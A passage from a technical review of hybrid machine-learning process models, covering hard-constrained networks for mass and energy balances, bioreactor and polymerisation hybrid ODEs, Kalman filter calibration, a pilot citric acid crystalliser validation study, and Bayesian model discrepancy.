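For the ether plant, KKT-hPINN's predictions violated the mass balance by only about 10⁻⁷, which is about the precision of the computer's arithmetic. The plain and soft-constrained networks both violated it by around 10⁻³.

KKT-hPINN was about a quarter more accurate than the plain network on the ether plant, but both errors were already around a tenth of a per cent of full scale. Correcting the plain network's predictions after training improved accuracy by only 2 per cent, as expected when little of the error is imbalance. Most of the benefit therefore came from training with the layer, which also improved predictions of the two ether amounts, although they do not appear in the balance. Chen and colleagues attribute the benefit to a better direction of learning. Faster learning may also have contributed, because every model had the same 1,000 passes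 through the data.

They also report that correcting after training sometimes made predictions worse. By the theorem, the correction can't increase a single network's error on balanced data if the correction and the error use the same scaling. They were probably comparing separately trained networks, which could explain the worse predictions. In the ether plant, the error on the two ether amounts went from 1.090 to 1.086, even though the correction can't change those amounts.

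None of the tests lay outside the training range. The test runs came from the same simulated datasets as the training runs, and the team varied only the share they withheld, from 20 to 40 per cent. They always judged the predictions against the simulator's output.

### Soft against hard

The network trained with the soft constraint had four times the plain network's error on the ether plant, and it did not satisfy the balance noticeably better. This is surprising because the data satisfied the balance, so a perfect fit would have incurred no penalty. The problem was in the training, as it often was with the heat equation, and Chen and colleagues blame the choice of penalty weight.

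Mohammadi and colleagues tested the soft constraint more fairly. They simulated a stirred tank in which two substances combine reversibly into a third, tried 30 settings of the penalty weights, and kept the one with the smallest violations. The plain, soft-constrained and hard-constrained networks then had nearly identical prediction errors. The soft constraint reduced the violations modestly, and the hard constraint reduced them by several orders of magnitude more. A well-tuned penalty therefore need not harm accuracy, but it is a poor way to make predictions satisfy the mass balance.

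Chen and colleagues left out the simplest alternative, which is to predict all outlets but one and get the last by subtraction. This also balances exactly, but it puts the whole imbalance into one stream. In the invented plant, keeping the product at 60 makes the waste water 40, which doubles the squared error from 100 to 200. Keeping the waste water at 30 makes the product 70, which reduces the error to zero. The accuracy depends on which stream the engineer computes last, whereas the projection never does worse than the raw prediction.

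Another option is to have networks predict the reaction and use ordinary mass-balance equations to calculate the flows. *Superstructure Optimization with Embedded Neural Networks for Sustainable Aviation Fuel Production* (Klimek, Plate and colleagues, 2025) does this with networks trained to predict how much of the feed reacts, what it turns into and how much energy this takes.

### Energy balances and limits

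A mass balance is linear because it only adds flows. An energy balance multiplies each outlet flow by its energy per kilogram, which depends on the outlet temperature. When the network predicts both flow and temperature, the allowed predictions form a curved surface, and the right-angle argument no longer holds.

Correcting a prediction to satisfy the balance exactly can make it less accurate. Suppose a stream must carry 100 kW, and its true values are 5 kg/s and 20 kJ/kg. A network predicts 13 kg/s and 12 kJ/kg, which gives 156 kW. The nearest pair of values that gives 100 kW is about 10.7 kg/s and 9.4 kJ/kg, but moving the prediction there raises the squared error from 128 to about 146. Lastrucci and Schweidtmann acknowledge that the correction is not guaranteed to improve the prediction. During training, their program discards the correction whenever it increases the error.

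*Picard-KKT-hPINN* (Lastrucci, Gromotka and colleagues, 2025) treats the predicted temperature as correct. This makes the energy balance linear in the flows, so the usual formula applies, but the flows must be adjusted to compensate for any error in the temperature. The models were trained on 20,000 simulated runs of a methanol reactor. The average percentage error was 0.81 for a plain network, 0.58 with only the atoms balanced and 0.71 with energy balanced as well. With 35 per cent of the data (7,000 runs), the model with both balances explained about three quarters of the variation, while the other two did worse than always predicting the average. However, 7,000 noise-free runs should be plenty for a network with one small hidden layer, so the weaker models may just have needed longer training.

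A layer can also enforce inequalities, such as a maximum sulphur content. Lastrucci and Schweidtmann fitted a curve that must stay inside a known envelope, using training values that a simulated measurement bias had pushed outwards. The plain network broke the upper limit in 15 per cent of its test predictions, the soft-constrained one in 4 per cent and the hard-constrained one never. All three were about equally accurate. The bias did not weaken the guarantee this time because it affected only the training values, and the limits were correct. *Physics-Constrained Flow Matching* (Utkarsh, Cai and colleagues, 2025) applies similar corrections while a generative model produces a solution, without retraining the model.

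### What exactness costs

Enforcing linear balances adds almost no computation. Enforcing the energy balance in the methanol reactor lengthened training by about 15 per cent. Methods that handle any nonlinear constraint repeat the correction until the balance closes, which can take far longer. Lastrucci and Schweidtmann timed several of these methods on two problems that Iftakher and colleagues had introduced. One is a distillation column that separates refrigerants, and the other blends feeds with different sulphur contents into two products with sulphur limits.

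| Model | Refrigerants: squared error | Refrigerants: training, minutes | Blending: squared error | Blending: training, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 | 64 | 10 |
| Iftakher and colleagues' layer | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 644 | 54 | 1,029 |
| The same layer, faster code | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 7 | 48 | 57 |
| Lastrucci and Schweidtmann's layer | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 7 | 61 | 67 |

All the constrained models were less accurate than the plain network on the refrigerants and more accurate on the blending, some slightly and some clearly. In Iftakher and colleagues' own blending test, however, the hard constraint had raised the error from 68 to 92.

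In their original refrigerant test, the hard-constrained network did much worse than the plain network, with a squared error of 0.11 against 4 × 10⁻⁸. This was probably because the simulated data conflicted with the rules. The plain network matched the data almost perfectly but broke the six rules by 0.24 on average, so the data must have broken them too. When Iftakher and colleagues kept only the four rules the data obeyed, the hard-constrained network had the lower error. In the later rerun, the plain network's average violation was only 0.0002, and the original layer's error was a thousandth of what it had been.

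Outside the training range, methods for enforcing curved constraints lose much of the linear layer's advantage. Lastrucci and Schweidtmann's repeated correction is certain to converge only if the raw prediction starts close enough to a point that satisfies the constraints, and a network that is extrapolating may start far away. Mohammadi and colleagues avoid the repetition by dividing the input range into intervals and replacing the curve with a straight line in each. The balance then holds only as closely as the lines fit the curve, and the fit is worse when temperature varies, because reaction rates change steeply with it. Their intervals cover feed concentrations from 0.5 to 1.5 moles per litre. By the published formula, a feed of 1.6 belongs to no interval, so every correction switches off and the model predicts that nothing leaves the tank. Extending the outermost intervals would remove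 the zeros, but the straight lines would drift further from the true balance as the feed moved away from the data.

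## Bioreactors and polymerisation: a network inside balance equations

A correction layer repairs a network's prediction afterwards. For processes that change over time, engineers can instead start with the balances, written as differential equations, and use a network only for the rates they cannot calculate, such as how fast cells grow. Psichogios and Ungar (1992) introduced this design in *A hybrid neural network-first principles approach to process modeling* for a fed-batch bioreactor, a tank of living cells that an operator feeds during the run and empties at the end.

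The method suits bioreactors because it is hard to predict how fast cells grow, even though what goes into the tank is easy to measure. Growth depends on temperature, acidity, nutrients and the history of the culture, and no formula derived from first principles covers all of these.

### Three balances and one unknown

In the simplest version, the tank holds V litres of liquid, and each litre contains X grams of cells and S grams of sugar. Feed containing S_f grams of sugar per litre enters at F litres per hour.

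dX/dt = μX − (F/V)X

dS/dt = −(μ/Y)X + (F/V)(S_f − S)

dV/dt = F

The growth rate μ is the unknown. At 0.05 per hour, each gram of cells produces another 0.05 grams in an hour. The yield Y is the mass of cells that a gram of sugar produces. The terms with F/V describe the feed, which adds sugar and dilutes the cells. A small network predicts μ from the sugar concentration, temperature and acidity. A solver then solves the three equations in short time steps, using a new μ from the network at each step.

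The balances hold for any weights, so they are a hard constraint. Multiplying the first two equations by the volume and adding them gives

d/dt [V(X + YS)] = F·Y·S_f

With no feed, X + YS stays constant whatever growth rate the network returns, where X is the cell concentration, S the sugar concentration and Y the yield. A litre that starts with 1 gram of cells and 10 grams of sugar, with a yield of 0.5, always has X + YS = 6, so the cells can never exceed 6 grams as long as growth stops when the sugar runs out. The balances don't ensure that growth stops, and a network that returned a positive growth rate at zero sugar would drive the sugar below zero and the cells above 6 grams. To prevent this, engineers can multiply the network's output by a factor that falls to zero with the sugar, such as S/(S + K), where K is a positive constant.

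The guarantee also weakens as the network supplies more of the rates. Hamster cells, which make many antibody drugs, turn part of their sugar into lactate without growing much, so a fixed yield of cells from sugar describes them badly. If the network supplies separate rates for growth, sugar consumption and product formation, each balance still accounts for feeding and dilution, but nothing ties the cells produced to the sugar consumed. The model could then predict more cells without more sugar consumed.

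An engineer can read the growth rate off the model at any moment and compare it with experience. A rate of 0.05 per hour means the cells double every 14 hours, but a rate of 2 per hour would mean they double every 21 minutes, which is impossible for hamster cells. *Hybrid modeling for biopharmaceutical processes* (Narayanan, von Stosch and colleagues, 2023) lists other rates that engineers have extracted from such models, including sugar consumption and maintenance (the sugar cells use just to stay alive).

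A rate read from a hybrid model can still be wrong, as the vinyl acetate hybrid showed. Counts of living cells determine only the difference between the growth and death rates. A culture that grows at 0.05 and dies at 0.01 per hour produces the same curve as one that grows at 0.04 and doesn't die. Counting dead cells too would distinguish them, at least until the dead cells begin to dissolve.

### Training on a rate that nobody measures

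Training needs a target, and laboratories measure cells and sugar, often only once a day, rather than μ. The program therefore has to work out how a small change in one of the network's weights would alter the predicted cell count hours or days later. Let w be the weight and s = ∂X/∂w. For a network whose only changing input is the sugar concentration, differentiating the cell balance gives

ds/dt = (μ − F/V)s + X(∂μ/∂w + ∂μ/∂S · ∂S/∂w)

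The first term carries forward the effect that the weight has had on the cells so far. The second adds the weight's present effect, directly through μ and indirectly through the sugar. A similar equation gives ∂S/∂w. The solver runs these sensitivity equations alongside the balances, starting from zero because the weights can't change the cells the operator put in. At each measurement, the program multiplies s by the prediction error. The sum of these products gives the direction in which to move w. Newer programs get the same slopes by automatic differentiation through the solver.

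When the growth rate is a single constant and there is no feed, the sensitivity to μ is tX, so the same error in the rate matters more the longer the culture runs. Suppose the true rate is 0.05 per hour and the network returns 0.06. Over 8 hours the cells multiply 1.49-fold and the model predicts 1.62-fold, an error of about 8 per cent. After 24 hours the error is 27 per cent, and after three days the model would predict about twice the true number of cells. The rate is also hard to learn, because a single count at 8 hours that is 8 per cent too high is enough to turn a true rate of 0.05 into an estimate of 0.06.

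The sugar balance eventually limits the error. In the litre with 10 grams of sugar, the model predicts that the sugar will run out after 30 hours, whereas it actually runs out after 36. The predicted cell mass is 35 per cent too high at hour 30, but from hour 36 it is correct at 6 grams, even though the growth rate is wrong by a fifth. An operator who relied on the model to decide when to start feeding would still start six hours early.

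### When a good formula already exists

Psichogios and Ungar compared their hybrid with two established ways of estimating an unmeasured rate. An extended Kalman filter runs a model of the process and, at each measurement, shifts its estimates towards the reading by an amount that depends on the uncertainty of both. Nonlinear programming searches for the values that best fit a whole series of measurements. *From Shallow to Deep Bioprocess Hybrid Modeling* (2023) reports that both methods beat the hybrid when a detailed mechanistic model was available. The abstract of the 1992 paper mentions only the opposite case, in which there was no model of the unmeasured rate and the hybrid gave better estimates.

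The two results are consistent because a formula of the right form needs data only to fix its constants, as in the vinyl acetate study, while a network must also learn the form. Later work gives a rough idea of how much data each kind of model needs. In GEN's *how hybrid models could accelerate process scaleup*, a news report for the biotechnology industry, Mariana Albino describes a comparison from Narayanan's group in which all the models predicted adequately within the training range. The data-driven model needed 50 training runs, the hybrids 30 and the mechanistic model 10, though the mechanistic model's error was higher.

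Even when its rate is less accurate than that of the two estimation methods, the hybrid lets an engineer try out a new feeding plan before using it, because the network gives the growth rate as a function of the conditions. A filter estimates only the current rate. If a rough formula for the rate exists, a network can also correct it instead of replacing it, as in *Leveraging Biokinetic Knowledge Priors for Data-Scarce Bioprocess Modeling* (2026).

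Psichogios and Ungar worked with simulated data. According to the 2023 review, Schubert and colleagues applied the design to a real baker's yeast process in 1994 and saw that someone has to decide where the network's output is reliable. They added rules for this, and the model adjusted itself when conditions left the network's training range. Two years later, Preusting and colleagues used similar rules in a model of production-scale penicillin to set the relative weights of the network and a conventional rate formula. This is close to the draft EU annex's suggestion that a model return "undecided".

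### Changes that the balances cover

Whether a hybrid model extrapolates depends on which input leaves the training range. *A review and perspective on hybrid modeling methodologies* (Schweidtmann, Zhang and von Stosch, 2024) gives an example with three inputs, each with a high and a low setting. A network that must learn how all three act together needs eight experiments. If theory gives the effect of the third input as x₃/(x₃ + p), the network has to learn only the other two, and four experiments are enough. The model can then also predict for untried values of x₃, but not of x₁ or x₂.

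In the bioreactor model, the feed rate, feed strength, volume and starting amounts all appear in the balances, while temperature and acidity appear only inside the network. The model is therefore likely to fail at a new temperature. It may handle a new feeding plan, but a stronger feed raises the sugar concentration, which is also an input to the network. If the training cultures never held more than 5 grams of sugar per litre and the new plan takes the tank to 20, the balances still account for all the feed, but the network has to extrapolate the growth rate.

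Schweidtmann and colleagues warn that an error in the built-in knowledge biases the whole model, and that a known term stops helping once its mechanism no longer governs the process. For example, baker's yeast starts to make alcohol when sugar is plentiful, even with enough oxygen, and then produces far fewer cells per gram of sugar. A model that assumes a fixed yield of cells would be wrong under these conditions, and the network would have to distort the growth rate to compensate.

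### Therapeutic proteins from 3.5-litre cultures

Such models were applied late to hamster and other mammalian cells. Narayanan, Sokolov and colleagues (2019) made one of the first quantitative comparisons in *A new generation of predictive models*, using measurements from 3.5-litre fed-batch cultures that produce a therapeutic fusion protein. Mass balances described the tank, and a neural network estimated the unknown rates. The model had to predict the whole course of a culture from its starting state and settings.

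The hybrid was compared with two versions of partial least squares (PLS) regression, the industry's usual statistical method, which condenses many correlated inputs into a few weighted sums and fits a linear relation to them. The team's conference summary (Narayanan, Sokolov and colleagues, in *HyBrid Models*) reports that the hybrid had the lowest errors for living cells, glucose, lactate and the product. Its RMSE was about 48 mg/L for the product and 0.57 million cells per millilitre for living cells, against laboratory errors of about 30 and 0.5. The summary calls the product error close to the laboratory error, which is generous. If the laboratory errors are random and independent of the model's, removing them leaves a model error of about 37 mg/L for the product and 0.27 million cells per millilitre for the cells. The cell predictions were therefore about as accurate as the measurements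 could verify, but the product predictions were not.

The benefit of the balances is clearest in the glucose predictions. The operators fed the cultures from day 3, so glucose jumped at each feed and fell until the next. The hybrid reproduced the daily fall, while the PLS models could not represent the feeding properly. The jump can be calculated with simple arithmetic. If 3.5 litres at 2 g/L receive 0.1 litres of feed at 200 g/L, the tank holds 27 grams in 3.6 litres, or 7.5 g/L. A balance gives this result for any feed on any day, but a regression has to learn it from examples, which it can't do if every training culture received the same feed on the same days.

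The evidence on extrapolation is thinner. Narayanan and colleagues state that the hybrid model predicted accurately outside the observed operating conditions, but they omit those results from their summary. The journal article's abstract reports better extrapolation without giving a figure or explaining how they split the cultures. In their 2023 review, extrapolation means a change of operation, such as a new feeding strategy, a new mode of running the tank or wider limits on the settings. The balance equations already cover much of the first two but don't help with a wider temperature range, so a single extrapolation score can hide the difference. Five of the review's six authors work at DataHow, a company that sells process-modelling software, which is another reason to want details of how the cultures were split.

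### A polymer batch after the training data stop

Polymerisation offers a simpler test, because a closed batch has no feed. Free-radical polymerisation joins small molecules, called monomers, into long chains. An initiator breaks up when heated and releases highly reactive fragments called radicals. Each radical adds monomers one at a time until it meets another radical and both stop growing. *Hybrid Neural Ordinary Differential Equations for Data-Efficient Polymerization Modeling with Incomplete Kinetics* (Almanasreh, Mitsos and Cramer, 2026) models the polymerisation of methyl methacrylate, the raw material of acrylic glass.

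Monomer disappears at the rate k_p·M·R, where M is its concentration, R is the total concentration of radicals and k_p is a constant whose dependence on temperature chemists know. R is the difficult term because it depends on every reaction in the tank at once. The team replaced it with a network and wrote the balance in terms of z = ln(M/M₀), where M₀ is the starting concentration:

dz/dt = −k_p · R̂(z, recipe) and conversion = 1 − eᶻ

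Conversion, the share of the monomer that has reacted, can never reach 1 in this form, whatever the network's output. It could still fall if R̂ were negative, so the team used a soft constraint to discourage negative values, both in this model and in the models they compared it with.

The hybrid was compared with a network that predicts the next conversion from the current one, and with a neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE), which also uses a solver but has a network compute the entire rate, with no chemistry built in. All three were trained on the first 10 of 25 points in a simulated three-hour batch, about the first hour, and then had to predict the rest. They all followed the training points reasonably well. Beyond those points, the step-by-step network overshot and kept diverging. The neural ODE's curve was already too steep over the training period, and its error accumulated.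 The hybrid stayed close to the true curve to the end, with a slight upward drift when the ten points were unevenly spaced in time. The study presents this test only as plots.

The test included no model without a network. If the radical concentration changes slowly, z falls almost linearly, so a straight line fitted to ten points and extended could serve as one comparison. A mechanistic model with a few fitted constants could serve as another. Without such comparisons, the test shows that adding chemistry improves a network, but not whether the network improves on a chemical model alone.

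In the harder test, the models were trained on two complete batches at 55 or 60 °C, with random noise of 0.02 on the conversion, and had to predict a batch at 70 °C with a different recipe. The hybrid's RMSE was 0.013, compared with 0.31 for the neural ODE and 0.68 for the step-by-step network. Because conversion lies between 0 and 1, a model that always predicted 0.5 could not have an RMSE above 0.5, so the step-by-step network was worse than a constant guess. This poor result is understandable, because temperature and four starting concentrations can all differ between batches, and two batches are too few to separate their effects.

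The hybrid's good performance is harder to explain. Almanasreh and colleagues credit the balances with preserving the effect of temperature, but the equation above contains only k_p. By typical published values, k_p rises by about a quarter between 60 and 70 °C. The breakdown of a common initiator speeds up almost fourfold, which roughly doubles the radical concentration, since it follows the square root of the supply. The test batch also contained about twice as much initiator as the training batch that the paper lists, which adds a factor of about 1.4. Most of the acceleration should therefore come through R̂, the learned part, at a temperature absent from its training data. According to the paper's abstract, initiator breakdown and termination are among the reactions that remain mechanistic. If the program calculates those from their formulas and passes the result to the network, they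 probably account for much of the hybrid's performance.

The true curve in all these tests came from a simulator with the same monomer balance as the hybrid, apart from a small extra loss, and the same kind of temperature dependence. The simulator leaves out the gel effect, the best-known difficulty of this polymer. As a real batch of methyl methacrylate thickens, the long chains can hardly move, so radicals seldom meet and the reaction suddenly speeds up. This never happens in the simulator because its termination constants depend on temperature alone. The recipes contain about as much solvent as monomer, which would weaken the effect. But if a batch thickened after the first hour, a hybrid trained only on that hour would have no data from which to predict the acceleration, and it would still satisfy the monomer balance exactly. Almanasreh and colleagues list transport effects and the mismatch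 between model and plant as matters for future experiments.

### Larger tanks and other cell lines

Companies develop a culture in flasks and small reactors before moving it to larger ones, so a useful hybrid model has to work at both scales. The balances include the volume, so they are easy to transfer to a larger tank. They also assume perfect mixing, which is reasonable for a few litres. In a production tank of several thousand litres, however, the sugar is more concentrated near the feed pipe, and the cells pass through richer and poorer zones that a single value of S can't represent.

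Tests at modest scales have gone reasonably well. *Model Transferability and Reduced Experimental Burden in Cell Culture Process Development* describes a hybrid model developed on shaker cultures and applied to a 15-litre reactor. In real cultures at that scale, its normalised RMSE was about 11 per cent for living cells and 18 per cent for the product. The product was also harder to predict in the 3.5-litre study.

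*Hybrid modeling for in silico optimization of a dynamic perfusion cell culture process* (Agarwal, McCready and colleagues, 2024) models perfusion, in which fresh medium flows through the tank continuously and a filter keeps the cells inside. Its balances track living, dead and dissolved cells separately, because the filter holds back the first two but not the third. A formula supplies the growth rate, and a network supplies only the productivity, the amount of antibody each cell makes per day. None of the measured substances seemed to limit growth, so the formula slows growth as a "biomaterial" builds up in the tank. The biomaterial has its own balance, but nobody measured it, so an engineer can't check the model's value against a sample.

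Agarwal and colleagues trained the model on three cultures of about 200 millilitres and validated it on three others. The validation cultures used the same three flow rates with the other of two filter types, so they tested interpolation. Two further cultures had flow rates within the earlier range and a cell density of 65 million per millilitre, slightly above the earlier 60 million. Agarwal and colleagues overstate this result when they call it high extrapolation capability. The next two tests were stronger. In the first, they used the model to find a schedule of changing flow rates and then ran it, and the tank produced 50 per cent more antibody than the best training culture. This run physically checked the kind of optimum that turned out to be false for vinyl acetate, though it can't show whether a better schedule exists. In the second, the model described two cultures of 5 litres, 25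 times the volume it was trained on.

Adapting the model to a new cell line is harder than adapting it to a new tank, because the tank's volume can be measured and corrected in the balance equations, but those equations don't determine how fast the new cells grow. *On the Prediction of pDNA Productivity Across Diverse Bioprocesses* addresses this partly by training its models on 11 fermentations with different bacteria, products and media, then predicting three others. For unfamiliar conditions, it adapts the trained models using a few additional experiments.

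Yu, del Rio Chanona and Kontoravdi (2026), in *Model‐Enabled Knowledge Transfer Across Cell Lines, Culture Scales and Conditions*, used an ensemble Kalman filter instead of a network to adjust the 24 rate constants of a mechanistic model while a new culture ran. Earlier researchers had fitted the constants to one hamster cell line in 100-millilitre flasks. The filter runs 50 or 75 copies of the model, each with slightly different constants. When the daily measurements arrive, it compares them with the predictions and adjusts each constant according to how closely that constant and the predictions vary together across the copies.

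The growth example shows the size of such a step. Suppose the copies have growth rates around 0.05 per hour with a standard deviation of 0.01, so after 8 hours they predict 1.49-fold growth with a standard deviation of about 0.12. The laboratory measures 1.62, with an error of 0.08. The filter multiplies the difference by

covariance of rate and prediction / (variance of prediction + variance of measurement)

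which is 0.0012/(0.0142 + 0.0064), or about 0.058. The rate rises by 0.007 to 0.057, most of the way to the 0.06 that the measurement implies. A less precise measurement would move it less.

Yu and colleagues tested this on six sets of cultures, covering two cell lines, flasks and a 0.9-litre reactor, several feeds and a drop in temperature. They report that the filter reconstructed the cultures accurately and that its long-range forecasts improved as measurements accumulated. The filter does not need the large training set that a hybrid needs, but it does need measurements from the new culture of all eight quantities in the model, since the team could not know beforehand which of them the old constants would make the model predict wrongly. For medicines, the draft EU annex's ban on learning during use might also cover the daily adjustments.

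In one of the six sets, the operators cooled the reactor from 36.5 to 32 °C on day 6. The new temperature changed the rates at once, but the filter could correct its constants only as later measurements came in. Until then, its forecast used constants from the warmer culture.

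## A pilot crystalliser: how much freedom a learned correction should have

Engineers who put a learned part into a mechanistic model have to decide how much of the model it should replace. In the bioreactor models, a network supplied the whole growth rate because nobody had a good formula for it. Often a rough formula exists, and the learned part only has to correct it. *Evaluating Extrapolation of Modular Hybrid Process Models for Pilot-Scale Batch Separation Processes* (Villumsen, Huusom and colleagues, 2026) compared both approaches, and some in between, on measurements from a real plant.

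### Boiling down citric acid

The plant is a teaching crystalliser at the Technical University of Denmark. An operator fills the tank with 150 to 200 kg of citric acid solution, about half of it water, lowers the pressure to about 0.15 bar and heats the tank with steam. Water boils off until the solution can't hold all the acid and crystals form, which shows up as a sharp drop in conductivity. The liquid foams and can overflow, so the operator keeps adjusting the steam and the vacuum, and every batch runs differently. The team had data from seven batches. For each one, they used the models to predict temperature and mass from the first laboratory sample onward, starting 45 to 90 minutes before the crystals appeared.

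The mechanistic model has two equations. Water evaporates at the rate

r = k · (p_sat(T) · x − p_vessel)

where p_sat(T) is the vapour pressure of water at the liquid's temperature T, x is the share of water molecules in the solution and p_vessel is the pressure above it. The temperature follows from a heat balance:

dT/dt = [UA · (T_steam − T) − r · ΔH] / (m · c)

The first term is the heat that the steam delivers, and the second is the heat that the evaporating water carries away (ΔH per kilogram). The mass is m and the heat capacity is c. The team fitted k and UA to the data and calculated the vapour pressure with the Antoine equation, a standard formula with three constants for each liquid.

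They then gave the learned part more and more to do. The linear correction multiplies each of the two formulas, for evaporation and for steam heat, by a factor that changes linearly with T and x. The network correction computes that factor with a small network of one or two layers. Another version keeps both formulas but learns two textbook relations inside them as polynomials, vapour pressure as a function of temperature and steam temperature as a function of steam pressure. The network-only version replaces both formulas with a network.

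Even the network-only version is a hybrid model, because the evaporation it predicts still reduces the mass and removes the heat carried by the water. It is essentially Psichogios and Ungar's bioreactor design, with evaporation in place of growth.

### Holding out whole batches

To judge the models, Villumsen and colleagues used nested batchwise leave-one-out cross-validation:

1. Set one batch aside as the test batch.
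2. For each candidate setting of the model, such as a number of layers, train on five of the other six batches and score the model on the sixth. Do this six times, so that each of the six has a turn, and average the scores.
3. Take the setting with the best average and retrain on all six batches.
4. Predict the test batch, and record the error.
5. Start again with a different test batch, until all seven have had a turn.

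With ten candidate settings, this takes 420 training runs, plus seven for the retraining. The networks needed 10 to 30 minutes per test batch. The linear correction, which had no settings to search, needed about ten seconds.

Ordinary validation stops after step 2 and reports the best average as the model's error. That number is too low because the best setting was chosen partly by luck. Suppose ten network settings all have a true loss of 3, and chance shifts each validation score with a standard deviation of 1. The best of the ten will then score about 1.5 on average. A linear correction with nothing to tune has only one score, so its error isn't understated in this way, and ordinary validation can favour the network when the two are equally good. Villumsen and colleagues credit Varma and Simon with showing in 2006 that the nested procedure removes this bias.

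Some engineers also split a single batch into training and validation data. The validation readings are then minutes away from training readings, so a network can predict them well by interpolating. Good validation results are therefore little evidence that the network will predict the next batch well.

### The results

The loss combines the errors in temperature and mass as fractions of typical values, 70 °C and 120 kg. The table gives it in hundredths, so a loss of 1.88 would mean an error of about 1.3 °C if it were all in temperature, or 2.3 kg if it were all in mass. The ± is the standard deviation across the seven test batches.

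| Model | Training loss | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | 2.77 | 3.32 ± 1.01 |
| Linear correction | 1.85 | 1.88 ± 0.61 |
| Network correction | 1.79 | 2.27 ± 1.96 |
| Learned sub-relations | 2.33 | 13.4 ± 2.49 |
| Network-only | 1.20 | 2.91 ± 2.77 |

The network-only model, which contains the least physics, fitted the training batches best. On held-out batches, the ranking of the linear correction, the network correction and the network-only model reversed. The mechanistic model fitted worse than all three on both training and held-out batches. The data therefore support adding a learned part, but how flexible it should be remains an open question.

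Seven batches are enough to answer that only in part. The uncertainty of an average over seven batches is the standard deviation divided by √7. If we treat the batches as independent, the linear correction's lead over the mechanistic model is about three times its uncertainty, but its lead over the network correction is only half its uncertainty. The batches are not quite independent, because the test runs share training data.

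The spread of the network correction's loss is nearly as large as its average, which usually means that a few batches went badly. For example, six batches with a loss of about 1.5 and one near 7 would produce the figures in the table, and the network would then have beaten the linear correction's average in six batches out of seven. Villumsen and colleagues write that the networks got noticeably worse in certain batches. The losses for each batch would show how often the linear correction did better. But occasional large misses may matter more to an operator than the typical error, and the linear correction looks safer in that respect.

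It is also unclear how much the test measures extrapolation. The team describes the held-out batches as frequently lying beyond the training range. But for any one quantity, such as the tank temperature, at most two of the seven batches can go beyond the other six, the one with the highest value and the one with the lowest. Both corrections take two inputs, so at most four batches can fall outside their training range on at least one input, though others may combine familiar values in new ways. The network-only model also takes the steam and vessel pressures, so it had more ways to leave its range. Part of its trouble may come from having more inputs rather than from its flexibility.

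The team also tried a more detailed mechanistic model, using published vapour-pressure constants for citric acid solutions and a term for how strongly the acid holds on to water. Its loss was 4.82 in training and 3.42 on held-out batches. They conclude that the constants for pure water represent the process better.

Another cause is probably that the fitting program stopped before it found the best constants. The model did better, on average, on held-out batches than on training batches. That can't happen when a model is fitted as well as possible, because each batch is used six times for training and once for testing.

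### Why the polynomials failed

The learned sub-relations gave the worst result by far, although polynomials are much simpler than networks. Their loss averaged 13.4 over the seven batches with a standard deviation of 2.49, so no batch can have had a loss below about 7, and the model failed on all of them. Extrapolation in the measured temperature can't explain this, since it affects at most two batches.

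The position of the polynomial in the equation is a better explanation. In a solution at 70 °C that is three-quarters acid by weight, about 78 per cent of the molecules are water. Pure water at that temperature has a vapour pressure of 0.31 bar, so the solution's is about 0.24 bar. Subtracting the vessel's pressure of 0.15 bar leaves 0.09 bar to drive evaporation. If the polynomial overestimates the vapour pressure by 10 per cent, the model evaporates water about 26 per cent too fast. If the estimate is 40 per cent too low, the model predicts that water condenses into the tank. A correction factor that is 10 per cent off makes the rate only 10 per cent wrong.

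Errors in the predicted temperature can also compound. Hotter liquid normally evaporates faster, which cools it, so small errors shrink. But if the fitted vapour-pressure polynomial turned downwards at high temperatures, a predicted temperature that was slightly too high would reduce the predicted evaporation and rise further. It could then leave the training range even in a batch whose real temperature never did. Villumsen and colleagues attribute the failure to nonlinear relations amplifying small fitting errors, but they don't show the fitted curves. When they learned only the heat input and kept the evaporation formula, the model did about as well as the network correction, which suggests that the learned vapour pressure caused the failure. A monotonicity constraint requiring vapour pressure to rise with temperature would have ruled out the runaway.

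### Predicting when crystals form

An operator mainly wants to know when the crystals will appear. Citric acid saturates at a concentration of 0.246·T + 59.17 per cent by weight (T in °C, above 40 °C), but crystals form only when the concentration exceeds this by some margin. The team estimated the margin from the training batches, at 3.8 percentage points on average, and applied it to the held-out batch. With the linear correction, the predicted time was within ten minutes of the actual time in six of the seven batches. The seventh crystallised late, at a lower temperature, where the fixed margin probably doesn't hold.

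The RMSE of the predicted onset time was 6.7 minutes with the linear correction and 8.6 with the mechanistic model alone. The gap is small because the onset depends mostly on the mass, which the mechanistic model predicted fairly well. For example, a tank that starts with 175 kg of 50 per cent solution holds 87.5 kg of acid. At 70 °C, crystals form at about 80.2 per cent, when 109 kg of solution is left. If the model's temperature is 2 °C too high, the predicted mass at onset changes by less than a kilogram. The mechanistic model's main weakness was temperature. It explained only 13 per cent of the temperature variation in held-out batches, while the linear correction explained 78 per cent.

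### What statisticians know about learned corrections

Statisticians met the same problem a quarter of a century ago. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian calibration of computer models*, treated a measurement as the sum of three parts:

measurement = simulator(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise

Here x denotes the settings, θ the simulator's unknown constants, and δ the discrepancy, which is the error that remains even with the best constants. They modelled δ as a Gaussian process and estimated it together with θ.

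Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, examined this using an imaginary machine that turns effort x into work. The simulator is βx, and the true value of β is 0.65, but the machine loses some work to friction and delivers 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, reports that fitting β without a discrepancy term gives 0.565 from readings at efforts between 0.1 and 4, and 0.529 from readings between 2 and 6. More data reduce the uncertainty in β but do not correct the estimate.

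Adding the discrepancy corrected predictions within the range of the data, and these improved with more readings. More readings didn't help at an effort of 6, which is outside that range. For every β there is some δ that matches the machine perfectly over the measured range, so the data can't separate the two. Beyond the data, a Gaussian process gradually returns to zero, leaving only the simulator's prediction.

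Knowing the true constant would not be enough either, because the analyst also needs to know how the friction grows. At an effort of 6 the machine delivers 3.0, while the simulator gives 3.9 with the true β and 3.4 with the biased one, so the wrong constant extrapolates better. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true β only after adding realistic knowledge of the discrepancy, which in O'Hagan's account is zero and flat at no effort and falls as effort rises. These are physical constraints like those on the hardness model, but they apply to the correction instead of the prediction. Nuclear TALENT's *Introduction to discrepancy models*, a textbook chapter, warns that accurate knowledge of this kind is often hard to supply.

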